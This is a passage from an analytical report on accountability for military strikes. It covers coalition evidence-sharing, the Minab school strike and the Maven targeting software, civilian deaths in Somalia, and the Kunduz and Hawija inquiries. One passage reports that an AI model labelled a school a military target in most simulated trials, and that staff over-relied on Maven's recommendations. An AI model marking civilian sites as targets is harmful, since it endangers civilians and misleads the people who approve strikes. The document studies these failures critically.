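These agreements concern public auditing, so a coalition would need a separate agreement for strikes. Before an operation, each participating state could name a cleared inspector and agree that the inspectors may together read every file on a disputed strike. In the invented case, the inspectors could compare Norway's full video with the clip in an afternoon.

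The security objection is serious because the group would see the secrets of several intelligence services, and one careless or disloyal member could expose them all. Reading the files on site, without making copies, would reduce that risk. Norway might still refuse if the full video revealed how well its camera works. A Norwegian inspector could then watch it alone and answer written questions, such as whether anything suggested that the vehicle was civilian. The other states would have to trust the inspector's answers, but they would know that someone had checked the video.

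Requiring consent for each case would let a government refuse when the evidence was embarrassing. It would be better for states to consent in advance, with narrow exceptions and a duty to explain each refusal in writing to the other states.

### Shared log formats

Investigators can combine logs from several countries more easily if the logs all use the same clock and the same number for each object. If the Norwegian drone's clock ran three minutes slow and each system gave the vehicle a different number, an investigator could match the nomination to the wrong piece of video.

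Allies have good reason not to store all their logs in one place, because an enemy who stole them could learn which sensors the allies trust, how quickly they approve strikes and at what hours their staff make mistakes. They can still use a common format while storing the logs separately. Each state could keep its own log, give its allies only the hourly hashes and release the relevant entries after a disputed strike.

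NATO's labels have spread slowly, so a complete format would probably take years. The allies could start with a few compulsory fields: time, object number, source, software version, user and action. Older systems could produce most of these without major changes.

### Contract terms

A buyer can require the supplier to export logs in a format that other companies' software can read, keep every version of its software used for targeting, and make engineers available to investigators. The contract can also require the supplier to tell all its military customers when one of them finds a dangerous fault. Without that requirement, Poland might discover that the software's summaries drop the word "possible" while NATO's staff continue to rely on them.

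Suppliers can object that design documents and training data are trade secrets. Governments also worry that an enemy who learned how a detection model works could find ways to fool it. Inspectors could read this material on the customer's premises, or the supplier could deposit it with an independent body that opens it only after a serious incident. The material could still leak under either arrangement, but the people who maintain the software already pose a similar risk.

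Weak bargaining power may be a bigger obstacle. NATO negotiated with Palantir alone, and British officials told their minister that no other platform was suitable. A buyer who says this in public is unlikely to win terms the supplier dislikes. Germany, which has several companies to choose from, can make access for investigators a condition of its contract.

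## The Minab school strike and earlier strikes that used Maven

Investigators of a strike by one country avoid most of the obstacles that a coalition's investigators would face. The Pentagon owns the missiles, the target database and the instance of Maven that US forces used when they struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. It can question its own officers without asking an ally. The Pentagon has published none of its findings more than nine months after the strike.

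### The strike and the number of dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Two cruise missiles hit the school on the first day of the war, according to a UN fact-finding mission. Just Security describes evidence that the missiles were American. Bellingcat, which investigates using public images, confirmed the location of a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base that same day. Munitions experts judged photographs of fragments to be consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country known to have used that missile in this war.

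In March an unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). The origin of the missiles is therefore the best-established part of the story, though the US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

The number of dead is less certain. The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, the same number that state media gave for children alone. The mission's count is the safest to use because the mission is independent of both governments.

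### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stands on land that once belonged to the military compound. By 2017 it seems to have had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that draws on a Bloomberg investigation. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

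In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database that the US military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one.

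The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both MIDB and its automated replacement, MARS, which is years behind schedule. Outdated data was already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the congressional audit agency GAO reported long-standing deficiencies.

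The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and had not treated Iran's navy as a top priority, which may be one reason nobody corrected the entry (The New York Times, 2026). No agency can recheck every building every year, but a database can automatically remove an entry from target lists when its last check is too old, until someone rechecks it.

According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the builders had finished the walls and a year after the image that showed the football pitch. It may therefore already have shown a school to anyone who checked for one, and a newer photograph might not have prevented the strike.

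American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which specialists check the intelligence behind a target, giving them another chance to catch such mistakes. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting.

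Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 the jobs were hard to fill. Such a shortage makes software more attractive to commanders and leaves fewer people who can spot its mistakes.

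Several news organisations attribute the strike to outdated intelligence. TribLive's *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites a US official and a second person briefed on the preliminary findings. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* reports that Centcom took the coordinates from old DIA data. A Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also ran describes a probable error on the target list. But the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests.

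### Maven's part in the mistake

In the first weeks, most officials who spoke to reporters blamed people rather than AI. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti this in March. Just Security reported that officials also said an error by an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely. The New York Times reported that investigators had nevertheless examined whether AI was to blame. It added that Anthropic's Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven to identify points of interest.

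Bloomberg's later investigation, which drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, attributes a larger role to Maven. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. The account also says that some Centcom staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that preparing lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

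The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. No published evidence shows that an algorithm examined a picture of the school and mistook it for a naval building. People had entered the classification and failed to correct it, and Maven then reportedly turned the old entry into a recommendation. An officer who saw the IRGC label in the records and then Maven's recommendation could easily have taken the second as confirmation of the first, although both came from the same entry. Erfan's headline, which has the Pentagon blaming AI, goes further than the article, which also describes outdated intelligence and staff cuts.

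US forces might have struck the school even without Maven, because an officer compiling the list by hand would have found the same entry. That officer might have opened a recent photograph if given hours instead of minutes, but earlier reviewers presumably had more time, and they left the entry unchanged.

The sources disagree about whether the software gave a warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". Erfan's summary of Bloomberg says that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence, and that it did not. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a program other than Maven, or if they warned about old data in general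 without naming the school.

This difference affects who has to answer for the strike. An officer who dismissed a specific warning would have to explain that decision. If no warning appeared, the people who approved and introduced the system would have to explain why its users expected one. A good audit log would quickly show what happened, because it would record which alerts appeared and who closed them.

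Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The company is right that the data belonged to the military. But if staff believed that Maven checked the age of the intelligence, either Palantir or Centcom had failed to make clear that it didn't.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg likewise described Maven as informing a human process and did not report that the software ordered the attack. It is still unknown what the person who approved the strike saw, and for how long.

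### The missing civilian-harm review

Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff assessed the school before the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. NPR reported that Pete Hegseth had sharply scaled back an office Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Erfan puts the cut to civilian-harm staff at about 90%, which left fewer than 20 people across the department. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one.

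One person could not have properly reviewed 1,000 strikes in a day as they happened. But the school was a fixed site, so it could have been reviewed before the war. In 20 eight-hour working days, even one specialist could have spent almost ten minutes on each of 1,000 sites, which is enough time to notice a football pitch. The cuts made a review less likely, but the process also allowed a commander to approve the target without one.

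Speed also matters because, even if 99.9% of the entries on a target list are correct, a day with 1,000 strikes will hit one wrong place on average. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the AI-supported systems largely did what their developers had programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His point is that the software can produce more targets but does not assess whether striking them will help win the war.

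### What the UN mission found

In its September 2026 report (A/HRC/63/61), the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack" at Minab, as quoted by EconoTimes. The mission, which the council created in 2022, also accuses Iran's government in the report of crimes against humanity against its own people.

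News reports word the finding differently. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) refers to "war crimes" in the plural, because the mission reached a similar conclusion about a second strike. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), that strike hit a sports complex and a residential area in the town of Lamerd on the same day, and the two strikes together killed at least 178 civilians. Erfan writes that the Minab strike "likely" meets the legal definition of a war crime, which is stronger than "reasonable grounds". A criminal court would require much more proof to convict anyone, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) points out.

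A breach of the law of war is not always a war crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the strike was a violation and not a "blameless mistake", because the military had failed to take all feasible precautions. That argument does not require intent to hit a school. A war crime is harder to prove because, as the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains, the attacker must have wilfully directed the attack at civilians or civilian objects, or launched it indiscriminately.

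An officer who sincerely believed that the building belonged to the IRGC could use that belief as a defence, but the defence would be weaker if the officer had dismissed an alert that the information was old. The conflicting reports about warnings therefore matter to any criminal case as well as to the Pentagon's inquiry.

### The unpublished Pentagon inquiry

The Pentagon's inquiry is a fact-finding investigation under Army Regulation 15-6. Lawfare reports that the general leading it is from outside the chain of command of those involved, and quotes an unnamed official as saying the inquiry would determine "not if this happened, but how". President Trump at first blamed Iran, later said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and then said he would accept the inquiry's results.

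Egypt Independent reports that the investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April. On 19 May the head of Centcom told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official later explained the delay by saying the failures went back years and needed further examination. This is plausible, since the analyst's note alone was seven years old. But CNN found that the Pentagon had also delayed a review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. If the causes lay in old intelligence, that review should have been among the first steps.

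By July, more than 120 days had passed without a final account (Associated Press, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 13 July, lawmakers publicly demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the administration a week (ARY News, *Probe of Iran school strike release demanded*, 2026). More than 120 Democratic members of Congress had also written to Hegseth to ask what role AI played in choosing targets.

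On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date by 26 October. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November to release the findings. The Pentagon had announced no date by late October and does not appear to have published any findings since the vote. Minority lawmakers generally need the majority's support to issue a subpoena, so the Republican losses in the elections may strengthen demands for the findings when the new Congress meets in January.

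Some details should stay secret, because an enemy could use a full description of the target database to hide its forces. But the Pentagon could, without exposing much, reveal whether anyone vetted the target and whether an alert appeared. Allies that supported the campaign need those answers too, because their legal position may depend on what they knew. Choosing a general from outside the chain of command gave the inquiry some independence, but the department under investigation still decides when others may read the result.

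### Changes to American targeting since the strike

Centcom has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Palantir has also added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag errors that human reviewers missed. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare entries with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. This check would take little effort, and it would have caught the Minab error if the map had labelled the building as a school.

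An automatic check can also make staff less careful. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 wrong entries, and staff working alone would catch ten. If they stop looking and rely on software that catches 16, four errors remain instead of ten. If the software catches only eight, 12 remain, and the list is worse than if staff had checked it alone. Centcom therefore needs to know how many errors the new software catches before letting people rely on it.

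Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a primary school in Iran a military target in 69–72% of simulated trials by Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). That model is newer than the one US forces used in February, and a simulation cannot show how Centcom's own tools perform. Centcom could run a similar test by giving its software old entries for buildings that are now schools and counting how many it flags.

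### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

While the Minab inquiry concerns one strike, Airwars and The Intercept looked for a pattern across hundreds. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) presents their study of Somalia, where Maven's image-recognition software arrived at the Baledogle air base in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so it could compare the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. The first three columns below use the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which is calculated from them.

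| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alleged US strikes** | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| **Minimum civilian deaths** | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| **Deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 | Up 32% |
| **Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians** | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | Up by about 40% or more |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If the 153 later strikes had killed as many civilians on average as the earlier ones, they would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike.

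The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine of the 64 earlier strikes to 31 of the 153 later ones. This is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one, with or without AI.

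Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased harm, and they cannot rule out that even more civilians would have died without it. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the figures do not show such an effect.

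Katrina Manson's book reports that Maven's first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain, and at times less than 10%. These figures may understate the software's accuracy in Somalia, because the developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. This suggests that the military tested the software where mistakes would attract less attention.

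A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot make that comparison. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not change this. According to The Intercept, the definition under discussion at the United Nations covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which leaves out Maven.

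### Two strikes with a known link to Maven

The first error in the 2019 Barisha strike was not in a database. The strike killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and maimed their friend Barakat. Maven detected the men's vehicle while most American surveillance was watching the Islamic State leader's compound, about 300 metres away. The algorithm was right by the standard developers use to measure accuracy, because there was a vehicle, but the detection did not show whether the people inside were fighters. A more accurate detector would not have saved the men, who might have been spared if Maven had missed their vehicle.

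Shabibi notes that the public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Manson's book. The NPR journalists whose investigation of the strike prompted a second Pentagon review therefore did not know to ask what the software had shown the ground commander on screen, or whether anyone had explained that the algorithm recognised vehicles, not enemies.

The US military was more open about air strikes in Iraq in February 2024. That month Centcom's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

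In late 2024 the military said the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. In July 2025 it confirmed the death of one man and said it had contacted his family. A US Air Force general signed a letter of condolence to them. The family received an acknowledgement that Barakat never did, but a letter of condolence does not explain why the target was chosen or what Maven contributed.

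### Which lessons apply to NATO's version

NATO had not yet bought Maven at the time of the strikes in Somalia, Syria and Iraq, and no public evidence links NATO's separate instance to the war with Iran. The Somali figures are especially weak evidence about NATO's system because they concern image-recognition software from 2017 and a campaign with its own rules. The cuts to civilian-harm staff were also an American decision. NATO's commanders can require a civilian-harm review before every strike, but they will need enough staff to carry it out.

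Old entries are a problem for NATO too, because it depends on its members for much of its intelligence. A member may correct an entry in its own database without the correction reaching NATO, just as the analyst's note about Minab stayed in a separate tool. NATO could refuse any fixed target that nobody has checked recently, and ask the supplying state to confirm its older entries before an operation begins.

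NATO also has to tell its officers what Maven does not check. Some Centcom staff reportedly expected it to catch outdated intelligence, and NATO's newer users could make the same assumption. The functions Palantir added after Minab may not be in NATO's version, since the alliance controls its own updates. Even if NATO has them, these functions can compare an entry only with the information that members let NATO see.

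A red card holder who reads the same outdated entry would probably approve the strike too. For a fixed site such as a school, the most useful second check is a recent photograph, which a small country can buy from a commercial satellite company.

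## What the Kunduz and Hawija strikes show about shared operations

Minab was an American strike, so one government holds nearly all the evidence. In two older strikes, near Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2009 and in Hawija in Iraq in 2015, officers from one country relied on another country's aircraft or intelligence. Nobody has linked either strike to AI. Courts, parliaments and journalists have since revealed much of what each country did.

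| | Kunduz, 2009 | Hawija, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who supplied the intelligence** | A local informant and video from aircraft | American intelligence agencies |
| **Who approved the strike** | A German colonel | The commander of the US-led coalition, then Dutch red card holders |
| **Who released the weapons** | American F-15s | Dutch F-16s |
| **Who investigated** | The NATO-led force, German police, prosecutors and parliament, an Afghan commission, the UN and the Red Cross | The US military, Dutch prosecutors and a Dutch commission |
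| **Who paid** | Germany, $5,000 for each of 102 people killed or injured | The Netherlands, for projects in the town but not to individual victims |

### A German order and American bombs

On 3 September 2009, insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German-commanded base. The insurgents brought in people from nearby villages to siphon off the fuel. The European Court of Human Rights reconstructed the night in detail in its judgment in *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021).

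A surveillance aircraft found the tankers shortly after midnight, and its video showed numerous people around them. An informant told the base that no civilians were there. When the aircraft ran low on fuel, a German sergeant asked the headquarters of the NATO-led force for another. Headquarters said it could send one only if troops were in contact with the enemy. The German commander, identified in the judgment as Colonel K., then declared "troops in contact", although there had been none.

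Two American F-15s arrived at about 1:10 a.m. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people, but the colonel refused and also rejected their advice to use heavier bombs. At 1:49 a.m. the jets dropped two 500-pound bombs.

The colonel's staff had called the informant at least seven times, but every call relied on the same source. The informant's description matched the video, which showed that the informant knew what the scene looked like. The video could not confirm the most important claim, that everyone there was a fighter, because the Taliban dressed like civilians.

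Nobody has established how many people the Kunduz strike killed. An Afghan commission counted 69 insurgents and 30 civilians, while the UN mission in Afghanistan counted 74 civilians. A German prosecutor thought the strike had probably killed or injured about 50 people, most of them Taliban. Abdul Hanan, a local villager, lost two sons, aged 12 and eight.

### What the German inquiries found

The first investigators came from the colonel's own base and reached the sandbank almost 11 hours after the strike. By then someone had removed the bodies. The colonel took part in some of the later interviews and received updates on the investigation.

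After six months of preliminary work, Germany's federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation into the Kunduz strike in March 2010 and closed it five weeks later. The prosecutor had the NATO-led force's classified report, the radio traffic with the pilots, the video and 164 folders from the defence ministry. The allies had therefore shared a good deal of evidence with the German authorities.

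A war crime conviction would have required the prosecutor to prove that the colonel expected the strike to cause excessive civilian harm. The colonel believed that only insurgents were present, and the other people in the command post said the same. The prosecutor also concluded that the attack was lawful and that any breach of the force's rules of engagement did not change this, because those rules were stricter than the law.

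A parliamentary inquiry was more critical in 2011, finding that the colonel had broken some of the rules of engagement and should not have ordered the strike, though it considered his decision understandable. It also called the strike disproportionate, whereas the prosecutor thought that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would not have been excessive. They differed partly because the inquiry judged the strike on information available later, while the prosecutor considered what the colonel knew that night.

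### Abdul Hanan's claims

Hanan filed a criminal complaint four days before the prosecutor closed the case, and the prosecutor did not hear him. In September 2010 he got access to the unclassified parts of the file. An appeal court then dismissed his attempt to force a prosecution, partly because he had not discussed the evidence thoroughly enough, including material that might clear the suspects. Germany's constitutional court defended this requirement, reasoning that a selective account could mislead the judges. But the requirement is hard to meet for someone who cannot see the whole file.

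Hanan and another relative also sued for compensation. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled that individuals could not claim damages directly under international law and that generally only their state could. Hanan would thus have needed the Afghan government to bring a claim against an ally fighting on its side. The court also held that German liability law did not cover harm to foreigners in an armed conflict abroad, and that no German soldier had breached an official duty in any case. It left open whether anyone could sue Germany over an operation under NATO command.

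Hanan argued at the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had failed to investigate his sons' deaths effectively. The judges unanimously found no violation of the right to life, according to the press release reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). But they held that Germany had been obliged to investigate, because it had kept exclusive power to prosecute its troops for serious crimes and because the law of war and German law already required an investigation. Afghan authorities could not legally conduct their own criminal investigation of the colonel.

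ECCHR's *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021), a statement by a Berlin human rights group, calls the result disappointing but the ruling significant for operations abroad. A European government that keeps the same power over its troops cannot easily use NATO's command as a reason not to investigate. The ruling does not help a family that wants answers from the pilots' government, because the United States is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

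Germany paid a total of $510,000 to the families of 91 dead and 11 injured people. The payments were ex gratia, meaning that Germany did not accept a legal duty to pay. They covered about twice as many people as the prosecutor thought the strike had killed or injured, so a payment did not mean that German officials agreed on who had died.

### What Dutch officers could check at Hawija

In Hawija the Netherlands supplied the aircraft, but it knew little about the target beyond what the Americans told it. Late on 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s took off to bomb a factory where Islamic State built car bombs. The bombs set off explosives inside, and the second explosion destroyed or damaged 680 buildings. The official Dutch count is at least 70 civilian deaths. *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents*, published by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that did field research in the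 town, puts the number at 85 or more.

United States Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015) describes how the coalition approved the target. American agencies reviewed the intelligence. The CIA agreed that the site was probably linked to Islamic State but warned about the residential neighbourhood next to it. The coalition's commander approved the strike on 29 May.

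Targeting staff spent hours reworking the Hawija strike plan to make the estimate of civilian harm "executable", according to an email quoted by The Intercept (2022). Such work can save lives, since a smaller bomb or a different angle of attack reduces the damage. But the standard American method for estimating civilian harm covered the bombs and not any explosives they might set off, which were the main danger in Hawija.

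The American investigator considered the explosion exceptional because 13 other recent strikes on bomb factories had caused no damage nearby. That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because even if one in ten such strikes devastated its surroundings, a run of 13 without damage would happen about a quarter of the time. Some of the 13 strikes also came after Hawija, so its planners could not have learned from them.

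The independent Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), known as the Sorgdrager commission after its chair, examined the Dutch part in the strike. The government's response, Ministerie van Defensie's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025), quotes its main conclusions. The commission found that the intelligence services had missed a large quantity of explosives. It also found that the Dutch detachment relied entirely on American intelligence, which its team at the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar could hardly assess for itself.

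The Dutch government had joined the campaign in a hurry, without filling all the targeting posts that mattered to it, so Dutch officers could check only in the final stages whether the coalition had followed the right procedures. Their red card holders did ask the Americans to move the attack from 9 p.m. to just before midnight, when fewer people would be outside. The commission called this careful. The later hour would have protected people in the street, but not those asleep in nearby houses.

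The commission found that proper staffing would have allowed a more careful assessment. An intelligence officer who knew how car bombs were made might have asked how much explosive the factory could hold, even if no agency had the answer. A larger team still might not have prevented the deaths, and the commission did not conclude that it would have.

### Four years before the public knew

The American investigation found in August 2015 that the Hawija strike had probably killed civilians. The Dutch public did not learn that Dutch aircraft had carried it out until the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC reported it on 18 October 2019. For more than four years, people in Hawija did not know which government to ask for an explanation.

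The Dutch defence ministry had known within hours that civilians might have died, because the detachment's commander telephoned that morning to warn of it. The written report on the mission did not mention the suspicion, though the commission thought it should have. A later inquiry cleared the commander, according to Ministerie van Defensie's *Nederlandse wapeninzet 2-3 juni 2015 Hawija, Irak* (2026). The inquiry checked more than 500 such reports and found a suspicion of civilian casualties in only one. Officers recorded only what they or an ally had observed, so a later search of the reports would have found almost no mention of civilian harm.

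On 9 June 2015 the defence minister watched a video compilation of the damage. The commission concluded that everyone in the room must have realised that civilian deaths were extremely likely, and that the minister should have informed parliament in confidence. Instead, parliament received incorrect and incomplete information. According to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025), the commission also found that the minister's statement to members that the pilot could have aborted the attack if worried about the risks was untrue.

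The Dutch government had some reason for secrecy. In 2014 it considered the threat from Islamic State so serious that it told soldiers not to travel in uniform. But it could have protected the pilots without misleading parliament, which can receive secret information.

The Dutch government also struggled to get permission to share American records. In a 2020 debate in the Dutch lower house, the minister acknowledged that it raised questions when journalists received information that an ally did not. The US military had released its investigation under freedom of information law, with the attacker's name blacked out.

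Some of the missing evidence was in the Netherlands. For 18 months, the commission repeatedly asked for video that a Dutch F-16 had filmed the morning after the strike. In November 2022 the ministry replied that no such video existed, according to a letter from the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025). The video turned up at Leeuwarden air base in March 2025, two months after the commission had published its report. A second inquiry found copies in the archives of two air bases and no sign that anyone had hidden them. It blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and confusion over terms. The commission had received a compilation containing parts of the video, but nobody had recognised them.

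### Claims and payments since Hawija

The Netherlands promised a voluntary €4 million package for reconstruction, according to Levant News' *Study says Netherlands ‘should apologize for 2015 Iraq strike’* (2022). That is about eight times what Germany paid after Kunduz, but none of it was for individual families. Rebuilding helps people who lost homes or jobs and does not require officials to verify every death, but it does little for a family that has to pay for an injured child's treatment. PAX's *Ten years after Hawija* reports that the commission judged the projects "too little, too late".

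The government apologised in March 2025, and the defence minister repeated the apology at a meeting with about 100 Iraqis in Hawija in January 2026. New projects are in preparation. But the ministry still refuses to compensate individual victims, as Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reported in June.

Victims and relatives have sued the Dutch state in The Hague, where the government argues that the strike was lawful. The commission left that question to the judges. It found serious failures in staffing, intelligence and honesty towards parliament, but none of these by itself proves that the attack broke the law of war.

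### How the coalition counted civilian deaths

When the coalition against Islamic State received a report of civilian deaths, American-led staff first assessed whether it was credible. For Hawija, they examined the strike video and images of the damage. An American general then appointed an officer to investigate further. The investigators counted the buildings precisely but cited press reports for the number of dead. CENTCOM's *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), which summarizes the investigation, gives a range of 70 to 74 alleged deaths. The coalition had no ground troops near the town, and aerial images of collapsed roofs do not show the people beneath them.

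On 22 March 2016, Dutch F-16s bombed a building on the university campus in Mosul that the coalition had identified as an Islamic State headquarters. Ministerie van Defensie's *Afronding intern onderzoek geweldsaanwending Mosul, Irak, 22 maart 2016* (2026) concludes that the building was probably residential and the strike probably killed seven civilians, who were there to move their belongings out.

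Airwars reported the suspected deaths to Centcom in 2017. Centcom rejected the report as "non credible" because the damage assessment had found no evidence of civilian deaths and because, according to its information, only Islamic State members could enter the building. The second reason was circular, because Centcom was using the belief that had made the building a target to dismiss evidence against that belief.

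Centcom did not tell the Netherlands about the report, because the coalition did not usually inform the country involved when it rejected a claim. The Dutch ministry learned of the suspected deaths from journalists in 2023. It then sent Centcom its own evidence and asked for a new assessment. In September 2025 Centcom kept its original finding without giving reasons, so the two allies hold opposite official views of the seven deaths.

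The coalition's practices could prevent the public from learning which country was responsible for a strike, and that country from learning about a complaint. Anonymity may have made it easier for governments to contribute aircraft, and it can protect crews from reprisals. But a government cannot investigate a complaint it has never received. The Dutch ministry is now discussing with partner countries how to share such reports. It also informs parliament within a week of opening an internal investigation into possible civilian deaths.

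In March 2026 the ministry offered the Mosul relatives the individual payments it still denies to victims in Hawija. It gave two reasons: the building had not been a legitimate target, and the ministry could establish the losses with high probability. The second reason favours victims of small strikes, because seven deaths are easier to verify than 70 in a ruined district.

### What a shared system with good records would change

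A shared analytics system could have prevented the confusion over the Hawija video by giving the strike one number and attaching it to every recording, report and later complaint. A search for that number would have found the copies at both air bases, and data lineage would have identified the clips in the compilation. The system could also have forwarded the Airwars report on Mosul to The Hague, but only if the members had first agreed to send every complaint to the country whose aircraft carried out the strike.

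Analytics software could have shown some warnings before the strikes. At Kunduz, a map of friendly forces could have shown that no troops were near the tankers when the colonel declared contact. The intelligence on the Mosul building was 50 days old, within the coalition's limit. The Dutch ministry now plans to decide before each operation how old such intelligence may be, and the software could enforce that limit as a national caveat. Before the Hawija strike, the software could have shown the CIA's warning about the neighbourhood to every officer who had to approve the target, if the labels on the intelligence allowed it.

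Software could have made it easier to see which facts were missing, such as the amount of explosive in the factory, though better records could not have supplied facts that nobody had. The distance at which a blast causes a given level of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive, so eight times as much explosive doubles the distance. Staff could have calculated how much explosive would endanger the houses about 150 metres away, then asked whether a bomb factory might hold that much. Software that showed only the standard estimate would still have hidden the danger.

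A shared screen would not have made the Dutch less dependent on American intelligence either. They would have seen more of it sooner, but would still have needed people with the time and expertise to question it. Image recognition could not have shown who was a fighter at Kunduz or Barisha.

A fuller log that recorded the informant's answers would have helped the German prosecutor check the colonel's account, because only one officer was present when they came in. Courts and governments would still have had to decide whether Hanan had a right to see classified files or sue Germany, and whether the Netherlands had to compensate families in Hawija.

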